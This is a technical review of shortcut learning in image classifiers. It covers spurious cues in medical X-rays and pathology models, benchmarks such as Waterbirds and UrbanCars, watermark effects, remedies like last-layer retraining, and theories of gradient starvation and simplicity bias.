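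The same team found little reliance on the surroundings in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.58, near guessing, while one that received only the disc scored 0.78. But that network may have measured the wrong thing. Enlarging the visible area around the disc only in the glaucoma images raised the AUC to 1.0, which suggests that the network responded to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. Cropping cannot expose a cue like this because it lies inside the object.

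### Medical foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large network that people reuse for many tasks, often by fitting a small classifier to its output. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) warn that every classifier built on such a model can inherit its shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

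They fitted a COVID-19 classifier to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on captioned medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. All 45 test images from NIH were negative, and the classifier got every one right. The mixed online collection contained both positive and negative cases. Accuracy on its images was 75.2%, and the classifier labeled 10 of the 25 negative images as positive. As in the pneumonia study, combining two sources made the classifier look better than it was.

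To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of X-rays that PubMedCLIP represented as similar. Their method traces the similarity back through the layers to pairs of regions, one in each image. In the examples they show, two COVID-19 X-rays counted as similar because both had writing on them. This may explain why so many negative images from the same collection were classified as positive, but the researchers didn't erase the writing to check.

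They did run a same-image test on ordinary photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing CLIP's most text-sensitive features from an early layer brought it back to 85.0%. The logo had little effect on two models that had learned from images without captions. SimCLR lost 0.3 points and Barlow Twins lost none. The shortcut evidently depends on how a foundation model learns, which fits the earlier evidence that captions teach CLIP to read.

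Foundation models for microscope slides also pick up cues to the hospital, because laboratories stain tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. When a classifier built on them named the wrong cancer, the error could be traced to slides of other cancers from the same centre. This is stronger evidence than showing that the models can identify the centre, because it links the cue to mistakes. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of 20 models found none fully robust, although models trained on more data tended to do better.

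Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, edited X-rays to test for a different kind of cue, the presence of another disease. Their program adds a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a normal X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Adding one finding raised the scores for unrelated ones in all four models tested. A foundation model called Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. These figures are hard to interpret because the program often enlarged the heart unintentionally, so some of the higher scores were correct. Training a classifier on both edited and real X-rays removed most of the effect.

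Models that answer questions in words can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested models in which the competing cue was the question, for example whether an X-ray shows a certain disease. The test kept the question and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient for whom the right answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer because it said yes to everything, so it ignored the object content in the strict sense. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the new patient had the same label as the old one. These three models do use the X-ray, but they gave the same answer to about half of the pairs that required different answers. A language model that received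 no image scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than two of the models that received the X-rays.

### Products in use

Hospitals already use commercial programs to read chest X-rays, and published audits of them mostly measure accuracy. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a 2026 study from several centres in two countries, checked one such program against CT scans. The program did best on findings that are easy to see, particularly pneumothorax and fractures, and its results varied between centres. Its good performance on pneumothorax doesn't rule out that it relied partly on visible chest drains, and the variation between centres could come from differences in patients or equipment.

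The test of the skin-cancer network remains unusual because it used an approved product and changed only one cue in images of the same patients. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of drains or side markers for a current commercial X-ray program. Side markers would be easy to test by swapping them digitally on a few hundred stored X-rays. Drains would be harder because erasing one convincingly means inventing the part of the chest behind it.

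## Backgrounds and watermarks, and what the network still knows about the object

A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains may never have learned what trapped air looks like, or it may have learned this but given the drain too much weight. The second fault should be much easier to repair, because the information is already in the network. Most research on this question uses backgrounds instead of drains, since a program can easily cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another.

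### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The other 240 show a bird on the wrong background, and only 56 of those are waterbirds on land.

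The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The worst group is normally one where bird and background conflict, so this is normally the conflict accuracy for the harder kind of bird. With only two classes, every error on a conflict picture gives the background's class, and random guessing would score 50%.

After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on test pictures but 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions.

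In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson varied how reliably the background predicted the label, then tested each network on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background right 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
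| Background right 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always right | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row followed the background in most pictures of its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode what it had learned. The results were similar when the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue.

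The network in the last row serves as a control. It had no background to use as a shortcut, but it still scored only 75.2% on ordinary scenes. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower worst-group accuracy by itself, so a low score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. The scenery was familiar in the second and third rows, so a shortcut is the likelier cause there.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's class scores are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The invented classifier with the truck sticker works the same way. The background can therefore determine the predicted class without reducing the bird's contribution.

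### Last-layer retraining

If the background merely outweighs the bird, new weights should be enough to correct the answer. The last layer of a network computes the score of class *k* as

*w*ₖ · *h*(*x*) + *b*ₖ,

where *h*(*x*) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from picture *x*. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the weights *w* and constants *b*:

1. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way, with the misleading backgrounds.
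2. They froze every layer except the last, which they discarded.
3. From labelled pictures not used in step 1, they took all those in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other groups. In this set the background says nothing about the bird.
4. They fitted a new last layer to the set, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and averaged the weights.

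Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the classifier gave up a cue that is right 95% of the time. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond hair is correlated with being female, worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

In step 3, refitting on new pictures worked better than refitting on the training pictures, probably because the network had already fitted the exceptions in the training set.

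### What the recovery proves

The new last layer receives only the frozen features. If it can classify the bird correctly on the wrong background, those features must contain information about the bird that a weighted sum can use. This is stronger evidence than the grey-background test, because a network could in principle stop processing the bird whenever a background is present. Switching off CLIP's text-reading heads gave similar evidence, but it changed the computation inside the network, while replacing the last layer leaves the features unchanged.

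Recovery doesn't show that the original last layer used the information. Judging by their outputs, Shah and colleagues' networks had not used a photograph placed below a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the design, placing a zero or a one above a second digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the upper digit always matched the class, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer gave high accuracy for the second digits and the clothing. Those networks had represented the lower half of the picture without using it to classify it. For cars and trucks, recovery was good when the upper digit matched the class 95% or 99% of the time, but not 100%.

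The same experiment exposed a weakness in testing with the cue removed. Blacking out the upper digit doesn't stop a network from using that region. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so an empty region can still count as evidence for a one.

It's also unclear when the Waterbirds networks learned their bird features. They were first trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned these features before they saw the misleading backgrounds. The order is clearer for the frozen encoders that Park and colleagues tested with planted textures, since the textures could not change the encoders' features. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the networks used for the stacked pictures were not pretrained.

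In other cases, retraining only the last layer recovers much less. When a ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on ImageNet pictures whose textures had been replaced raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%, so much of the preference for texture must lie in the features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading cues.

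### Following a cue through the layers

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) examines the layers before the last one to find out how deep in the network you can still undo a cue's effect by cleaning up the place where the cue was.

They used Waterbirds and a second dataset, UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) by Li, Evtimov and colleagues. This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who designed training patterns against pretrained networks. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture has two cues, the background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

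Wang and Lu made a copy of each picture without the cue, and kept only the pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score of the predicted class. They then did the following:

1. They ran both versions through the network and stored the values at every layer.
2. At one layer of the run with the cue, they overwrote the values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and recorded the new score.
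4. They repeated this separately for each layer.

*Withdrawability* is the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes:

*W* = (score with cue − score after swap) / (score with cue − score without cue).

Suppose "waterbird" scores 10 with a water background and 4 without it. *W* is 0.9 if the swap lowers the score to 4.6, but only 0.1 if it lowers the score to 9.4. The second measure, *locality*, is the share of the total difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's original location.

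Locality usually fell before withdrawability. Information about the cue had begun to spread to other locations, but overwriting the original location still worked. Deeper in the network, overwriting stopped working. Wang and Lu call this *lock-in* and define its start as the first layer where withdrawability drops below a threshold and stays below it for several layers.

| Dataset and network | Pairs in which locality fell first | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
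|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

This is probably because both kinds of network mix information from different regions as it passes through the layers. By about 60% of the way through, the regions that show the bird already contain information about the water, so cleaning the regions that show the water changes little.

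Some lock-in follows from the design of the test. Wang and Lu never overwrite the summary token, so if a transformer takes its answer from that token, withdrawability has to reach zero by the end of the network. The informative results are the depth at which lock-in happens and how much that depth varies between pictures. Lock-in doesn't make the cue's effect permanent, because last-layer retraining acts after that point and still corrects most of the answers.

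### Resetting the cue, and the need for a mask

Wang and Lu used these measurements to design a correction called Evidence Reset. The classifier itself stays fixed. One small added network chooses a layer before lock-in, and another fills the cue's location with values reconstructed from its surroundings. These are worst-group accuracies, averaged over the two networks:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
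|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| Cue removed from the picture itself | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining comes within 4 points of Evidence Reset. It leaves the class percentages much further from those for the cue-free picture, however, with a remaining distance of 0.61 compared with 0.14. (The measure is supposed to be 1 for an uncorrected network, but the reported value is 0.89, so these distances are approximate.)

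Training the correction requires cue-free copies of the pictures, but using it requires only the original picture and a *mask* that marks the cue's pixels. The mask is still a substantial requirement. In Waterbirds, a mask of the background also outlines the bird, so Evidence Reset receives the bird's exact position, while last-layer retraining does not.

Removing the cue from the picture is a fairer comparison with Evidence Reset, because both methods need a mask. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network scored 93.7% in the worst group when the background was plain grey, about the same as Evidence Reset. The networks differ, and the way of removing the background may differ too, but someone with a good mask might do nearly as well by painting over the cue.

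A mask is realistic for a sticker, because the sticker's designer knows what it looks like and can photograph the object without it. A mask is less realistic for a forged sticker with an unknown pattern. Zech and colleagues found differences between hospitals all over their X-rays, and it is hard to see what a mask would cover in that case. Wang and Lu leave cues without a specified mask to future work.

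### Watermarks on horses and cartons

In the best-known watermark case, the cue was in the dataset by accident. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag near the lower left corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe noticing the tag while comparing a deep network with an older type of classifier that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches.

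For each picture, the researchers divided the classifier's score among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares added up to the score, and showed the shares as a heat map. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and the older classifier's map highlighted the tag. When they erased the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These are individual examples, so they don't give a cue-choice rate.

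Average precision for horses was 80.5% for the older classifier and 81.6% for the deep network, so a standard comparison would have shown almost no difference between them.

The deep network used a different shortcut, the padding that had made its training pictures square. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes another deep network that did respond to the horse tag, as well as to bars and fences, after learning to separate PASCAL's horses from ImageNet pictures. The network in the 2019 comparison may have avoided the tag because it was pretrained, or because it trained on crops and mirror images, which would often have cut the tag off or moved it.

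Li and colleagues found a similar mark in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their sales contacts. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has such a mark. ResNet-50 classified 48% of those cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all pictures.

To test the effect, ImageNet-W adds a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters to every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. Larger models lost less accuracy. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons, perhaps because the web pictures used to train such models also include watermarked cartons.

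The drop has more than one cause. Covering the object can't explain the full 26.7-point drop, because marks in the same place but in other scripts or with simpler characters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.7 to 12.3 points. But the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which suggests that many of the errors were predictions of other classes.

Visible words can still mislead classifiers built on newer encoders. *SwordBench* (2026) lists combinations of objects and watermarked words that sharply lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The cue was introduced deliberately, by training the classifiers on pictures that were each watermarked with the name of their class.

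### When removing one cue makes another matter more

A picture can contain several cues, and Li and colleagues found that a remedy for one often made results worse for another. The table shows how much accuracy on UrbanCars changed from its ordinary level when one or both cues were wrong. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training on a selection of pictures in which the named cue no longer predicts the class.

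| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background wrong | Second object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced subset for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset for second object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, both cues balanced | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

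After ordinary training, a wrong background or a wrong second object alone had a limited effect on accuracy, but with both wrong, accuracy fell to 28.4%, far below chance. After training with balanced backgrounds, a wrong background no longer lowered accuracy, but a wrong second object lowered it by more than three times as much as before.

Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the second cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers another explanation, in which that reliance doesn't change. Suppose the car adds 2 points to the right class, and the background and the second object each add 3 points if right and subtract 3 if wrong. With only the background wrong, the total is 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, and the answer is correct. If training makes the classifier disregard the second object, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The background has the same weight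 as before, but the second object no longer offsets it.

The balanced-subset results fit this account well. Once the background had no effect, a wrong second object lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether the background was right or wrong (36.4 and 35.8 points). Accuracy with both cues wrong improved, as Alavi's theory predicts. Alavi proves that, in a simplified linear model, making a classifier insensitive to more cues never lowers its worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

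The theory also gives a condition for getting every group right. The evidence from the object must exceed the combined evidence from all the cues that remain. A cue that is right with probability *p* in a two-class task has a strength of

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)],

or 2.94 for *p* = 0.95. Two such cues add up to 5.89, so the object would have to identify the class more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them both.

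CutMix, a common training method that pastes part of one picture into another, probably increased reliance on the background, so not every case is a loss of support. With CutMix, the drop in accuracy from a wrong background rose from 15.3 points to 45.0, and the drop with both cues wrong rose from 69.2 to 86.5. The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures.

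Li and colleagues' remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, alters the training pictures in a different way for each known cue. Each kind of altered picture gets its own last layer, as do the unaltered pictures. A further layer estimates which kind a new picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy loss when both cues were wrong to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy loss from watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.2 without increasing its reliance on texture or background.

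The UrbanCars result depended on retraining the earlier layers as well as the last one. With the earlier layers frozen, accuracy still fell by 43.3 points when both cues were wrong, close to the 45.2-point drop with last-layer retraining. The features from ordinary training were apparently not good enough for a last layer to separate the car from two misleading cues, although they had been good enough to separate a bird from one. The comparison may be slightly unfair to last-layer retraining, which reused training pictures in this test.

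### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it requires | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue's value for every training picture | Waterbirds, worst group: 60.0% / 86.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set, with the cue's value for each picture | Waterbirds, worst group: 74.9% / 92.9% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | A list of the cues and a way to alter each one | UrbanCars, both cues wrong: 28.4% / 90.8% |
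| Evidence Reset | Cue-free copies for training and a mask for each picture in use | Waterbirds, worst group: 75.8% / 93.8% |

*Group DRO*, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error in whichever group is currently worst, instead of the average error. It worked well only with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, because a network that fits every training picture has almost no training error left in any group.

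The gains in the table aren't directly comparable, even on the same dataset. In Wang and Lu's tests, the Last Layer Ensemble reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% on UrbanCars, while Li and colleagues' figures imply 90.8% for pictures with both cues wrong.

Some methods try to work without cue labels. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network briefly, treats the pictures it misclassifies as likely conflict pictures, and gives them more weight in a second round. On UrbanCars, networks learned the background first and the second object soon after. With one pass through the data before the second round, JTT reduced the loss from a wrong background to 8.1 points but increased the loss from a wrong second object to 13.3. With two passes, it increased the background loss to 23.3 points and reduced the second-object loss to 5.3.

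Alavi's own method, Peel, uses one program to propose edits that change a suspected cue and a second to check that the object survived. Given a library of exact edits, Peel beat methods that use cue labels on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The check can matter a great deal, since one bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy to zero in a simulation with otherwise perfect data.

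For a boosting signal, most of these requirements are easy to meet. The designer knows which sticker is on each object, and can swap stickers to make a balanced set or leave them off to make cue-free pictures. But stickers don't predict the class in fully balanced data, so refitting the last layer on that data removes their benefit along with their risk. A designer could instead refit with stickers that are wrong some of the time, but even partly reliable textures lowered the conflict accuracy of the classifiers that Park and colleagues fitted on frozen encoders.

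## Why training favours the cue

Many networks that follow a misleading background still hold enough information to recognise the bird. Ordinary training must therefore make them rely too heavily on the background. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this can happen.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, +1 and −1, and receives two numbers for each image. The object feature *o* equals the label, and the cue *c* equals three times the label, so both are always right. The classifier computes the score

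*u*·*o* + *v*·*c*

and answers +1 if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so every step of gradient descent changes *v* three times as much as *u*. However long training lasts, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3.

Suppose training stops with a weight of *u* = 1 on the object and *v* = 3 on the cue. On an image of class +1, the object contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the cue contributes 3 × 3 = 9. The cue is three times as large as the object but contributes nine times as much, because its larger size also led training to give it three times the weight.

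If the cue is wrong, it outweighs the object: the score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the classifier gives the cue's class. If the cue is missing, the score is 1, and the classifier still gets the right class from the object alone, but its confidence falls from over 99.99% to 73%. Without the cue in training, the object's weight would have had to reach 10 to produce the score that the object and a correct cue produce together.

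### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that make a network use a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the right label (a cue's reliability). *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

They built artificial datasets in which each example had two hidden features, both noisy versions of the label. They set predictivity by changing the distance between the two classes' average values. They varied availability by multiplying a feature by a constant before mixing it into an input of 100 numbers, much like the cue of size 3, or by passing the feature through layers of a random network to make it harder to recover.

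Some use of the less predictive feature can be statistically correct, so one study measured only how far a network's reliance on it exceeded that of the best possible classifier. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

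A test closer to the case of a sticker used pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one of the features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when the larger shape was less predictive. In a similar test with birds on land and water, networks followed the bird more often when the experimenters removed patches of the background or turned it grey.

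### The theorem, and why linear models seem unbiased

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They rescaled each feature slightly and calculated how much the shape of the network's output function changed. The function is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂,

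where *a* is the factor that multiplies the feature and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in units of the noise. A larger *μ* means higher predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the greater influence. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, *μ* is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the greater influence once it is about 1.24 times as available.

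The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and the proof assumes small noise and uses an approximation to the network.

The same analysis finds no availability bias in linear networks, but this is consistent with the example above. The weights in its linear solution are proportional to *aμ*, which gives the same ratio of 1 to 3. The analysis rescales the features, which in a linear network changes only the overall size of the output function, and it uses a measure that ignores overall size. The measure is therefore zero for both features, whatever each contributes to the score.

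They also found little bias in linear models, for a different reason. Each feature in their experiments was sometimes wrong, so only one pair of weights gave the lowest squared error. A linear model trained for long enough reaches that pair whatever the features' sizes, by giving the larger feature a smaller weight. In the example, both features are always right, so many pairs fit equally well. Weights of 10 and 0, 4 and 2, or 1 and 3 all give a score of 10 on every image of class +1. Which pair gradient descent reaches therefore depends on the features' sizes.

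### Gradient starvation

Once a cue has reduced the error, little gradient remains for learning the object, as with the patterns hidden in training images. In the linear example, the gradient is about 11,000 times smaller at a score of 10 than at the start, and the cue supplies nine-tenths of that score. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they applied the term to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

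In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition of starvation. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training data. The proof covers two-class tasks and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

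The effect has been compared to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so training does not push it to learn chess.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large output scores instead of large weights. They tested it by training networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, one trained with the penalty 68.4%, and one trained on grey digits 73.0%.

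When the experimenters removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network was completely confident in these answers, but the penalised one was not. The penalty had reduced the colour's contribution enough for the digit's shape to outweigh it. However, the researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, and a designer wouldn't normally have those images.

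Following the colour was also the more accurate strategy in this experiment. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, less often than the colour did. Following the cue would be stronger evidence of a fault in training if the object always predicted the label and the cue was sometimes wrong.

### The margin account

Suppose the cue in the linear example is right with probability *p*. Images where the cue is wrong push its weight the other way, so the first step raises that weight by 3(2*p* − 1) for every 1 added to the object's weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this comparison to predict when a linear model will favour the cue. With a cue of size 3 and an object of size 1, the cue has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the model to favour it.

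With only these two features, very long training would eventually make the classifier drop the cue. An image's *margin* is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Linear classifiers trained with the usual error gradually approach the weights that make the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. The margin is *u* − 3*v* for an image with a wrong cue and *u* + 3*v* for one with a right cue. The smaller of the two is largest when *v*, the weight on the cue, is zero.

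In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed why this may not happen with real data. They added 298 random numbers to each example and made the cue ten times as large as the object feature. The object feature always matched the label, while the cue matched it 90% of the time. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on new ones in which the cue was wrong 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test.

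The random numbers gave the model another way to fit the exceptions, the 100 or so examples with a wrong cue. Each example has its own random numbers, so weights on them can correct the model's predictions for the exceptions and barely affect the others. Using the large cue for most examples and memorising the rest can take smaller weights than using the object. Puli and colleagues prove that the cue contributes more than the object if the exceptions are few, each example has enough random numbers and the cue is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

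A proposed remedy, *margin control*, changes the error so that it rises again once an image's margin passes a set value. Training then pushes all the margins towards the same value. If the object contributes *A* and the cue contributes *B*, the margin is *A* + *B* when the two agree and *A* − *B* when they conflict. These margins can be equal only if *B* is zero.

They tested four versions, including spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs. The ordinary network needed careful tuning to reach 72.8% on CelebA, and other training settings lowered its score by more than 20 points. Pezeshki and colleagues reported a larger gain for spectral decoupling on CelebA, from 40.4% to 83.2%, but they compared it with a weaker network, which could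 explain much of the difference.

Margin control wouldn't help with a cue that is always right. In the original linear example, every image already has a margin of 10, most of which comes from the cue. A designer who puts the correct sticker on every training image would need to include some images with no sticker or a wrong one before margin control could have any effect.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the hypothesis that gradient descent leads networks to use the simplest features that predict the label. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) sets out the strong form of this hypothesis, in which networks learn only the simplest features, even when more complex ones are more robust.

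Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. For a network with one hidden layer and two useful features, they proved that training favours the simpler feature. One threshold separated the classes on the first feature, while the second needed two because the classes alternated across three bands of values. Training made the first feature's weights large and left the second's close to their random starting values. In a larger experiment, a network relied entirely on one simple feature even though 249 complex ones were equally predictive.

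*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images used a few coarse patterns even though a larger number of fine patterns predicted the label better. The networks learned the fine patterns once the coarse ones were gone.

The strong form, that networks learn only the simplest features, is harder to reconcile with evidence that they also learn features they don't use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the task in which Shah and colleagues' networks ignored a photograph placed below a digit, and found that the strongest features inside the trained networks did respond to the photograph. Last-layer retraining on similar pictures had already shown that a network can represent part of a picture without using it. The networks therefore seem to have learned more than the simplest features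 but used only those in their answers.

The bias can also depend on a network's design and the order in which it learns features. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks whose specially designed units favour complex features over simple ones. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that features learned early tend to dominate a network's internal representation, but training on the harder feature first narrows the gap. That fits the better performance of pretrained networks, which have already learned object features when they first receive the cue.

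Puli and colleagues object that a preference for simple features early in training doesn't explain why networks fail to learn better ones later. Simplicity also doesn't explain their own result, because their cue and object feature are equally simple. Morwani and colleagues point out that there is no general definition of a feature. This makes it hard to apply the simplicity hypothesis to a photograph and predict which cue a network will follow.

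### Whether the object can catch up

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied what happens later in training. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input alone helps predict the label, so this rule is harder to learn than the cue, a third input that usually equals the label.

If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, a two-layer ReLU network provably ends up almost always right when cue and object agree and almost always wrong when they conflict. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the object rule alone. The cue's weights grow exponentially at first, and the large margins they produce then suppress learning of the object rule.

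In simulations where exceptions were more common, the cue's weights grew and then shrank, and some units began to learn the object rule. The network eventually formed separate groups of units for the cue and the object. It classified conflict examples correctly, though it still responded to the cue.

In a simplified version with one unit, the cue's contribution settles at log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and the object's weight then grows at a rate of

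2*p*(1 − *p*) log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

This value is 0.28 for a cue that is right 95% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. Learning the object therefore takes roughly three times as long at 99% as at 95%, and 20 times as long at 99.9%. At 100%, the classifier never learns the object. This may partly explain why classifiers relied so much more on planted textures when the textures were perfectly reliable.

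Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion about the amount of data. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is

(bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (bits per image to correct its errors),

where *N* is the number of training images. A simple cue gives the shorter description when *N* is small, because its rule is cheap. As *N* grows, the cost of its errors adds up, until a more complex and accurate rule is shorter overall.

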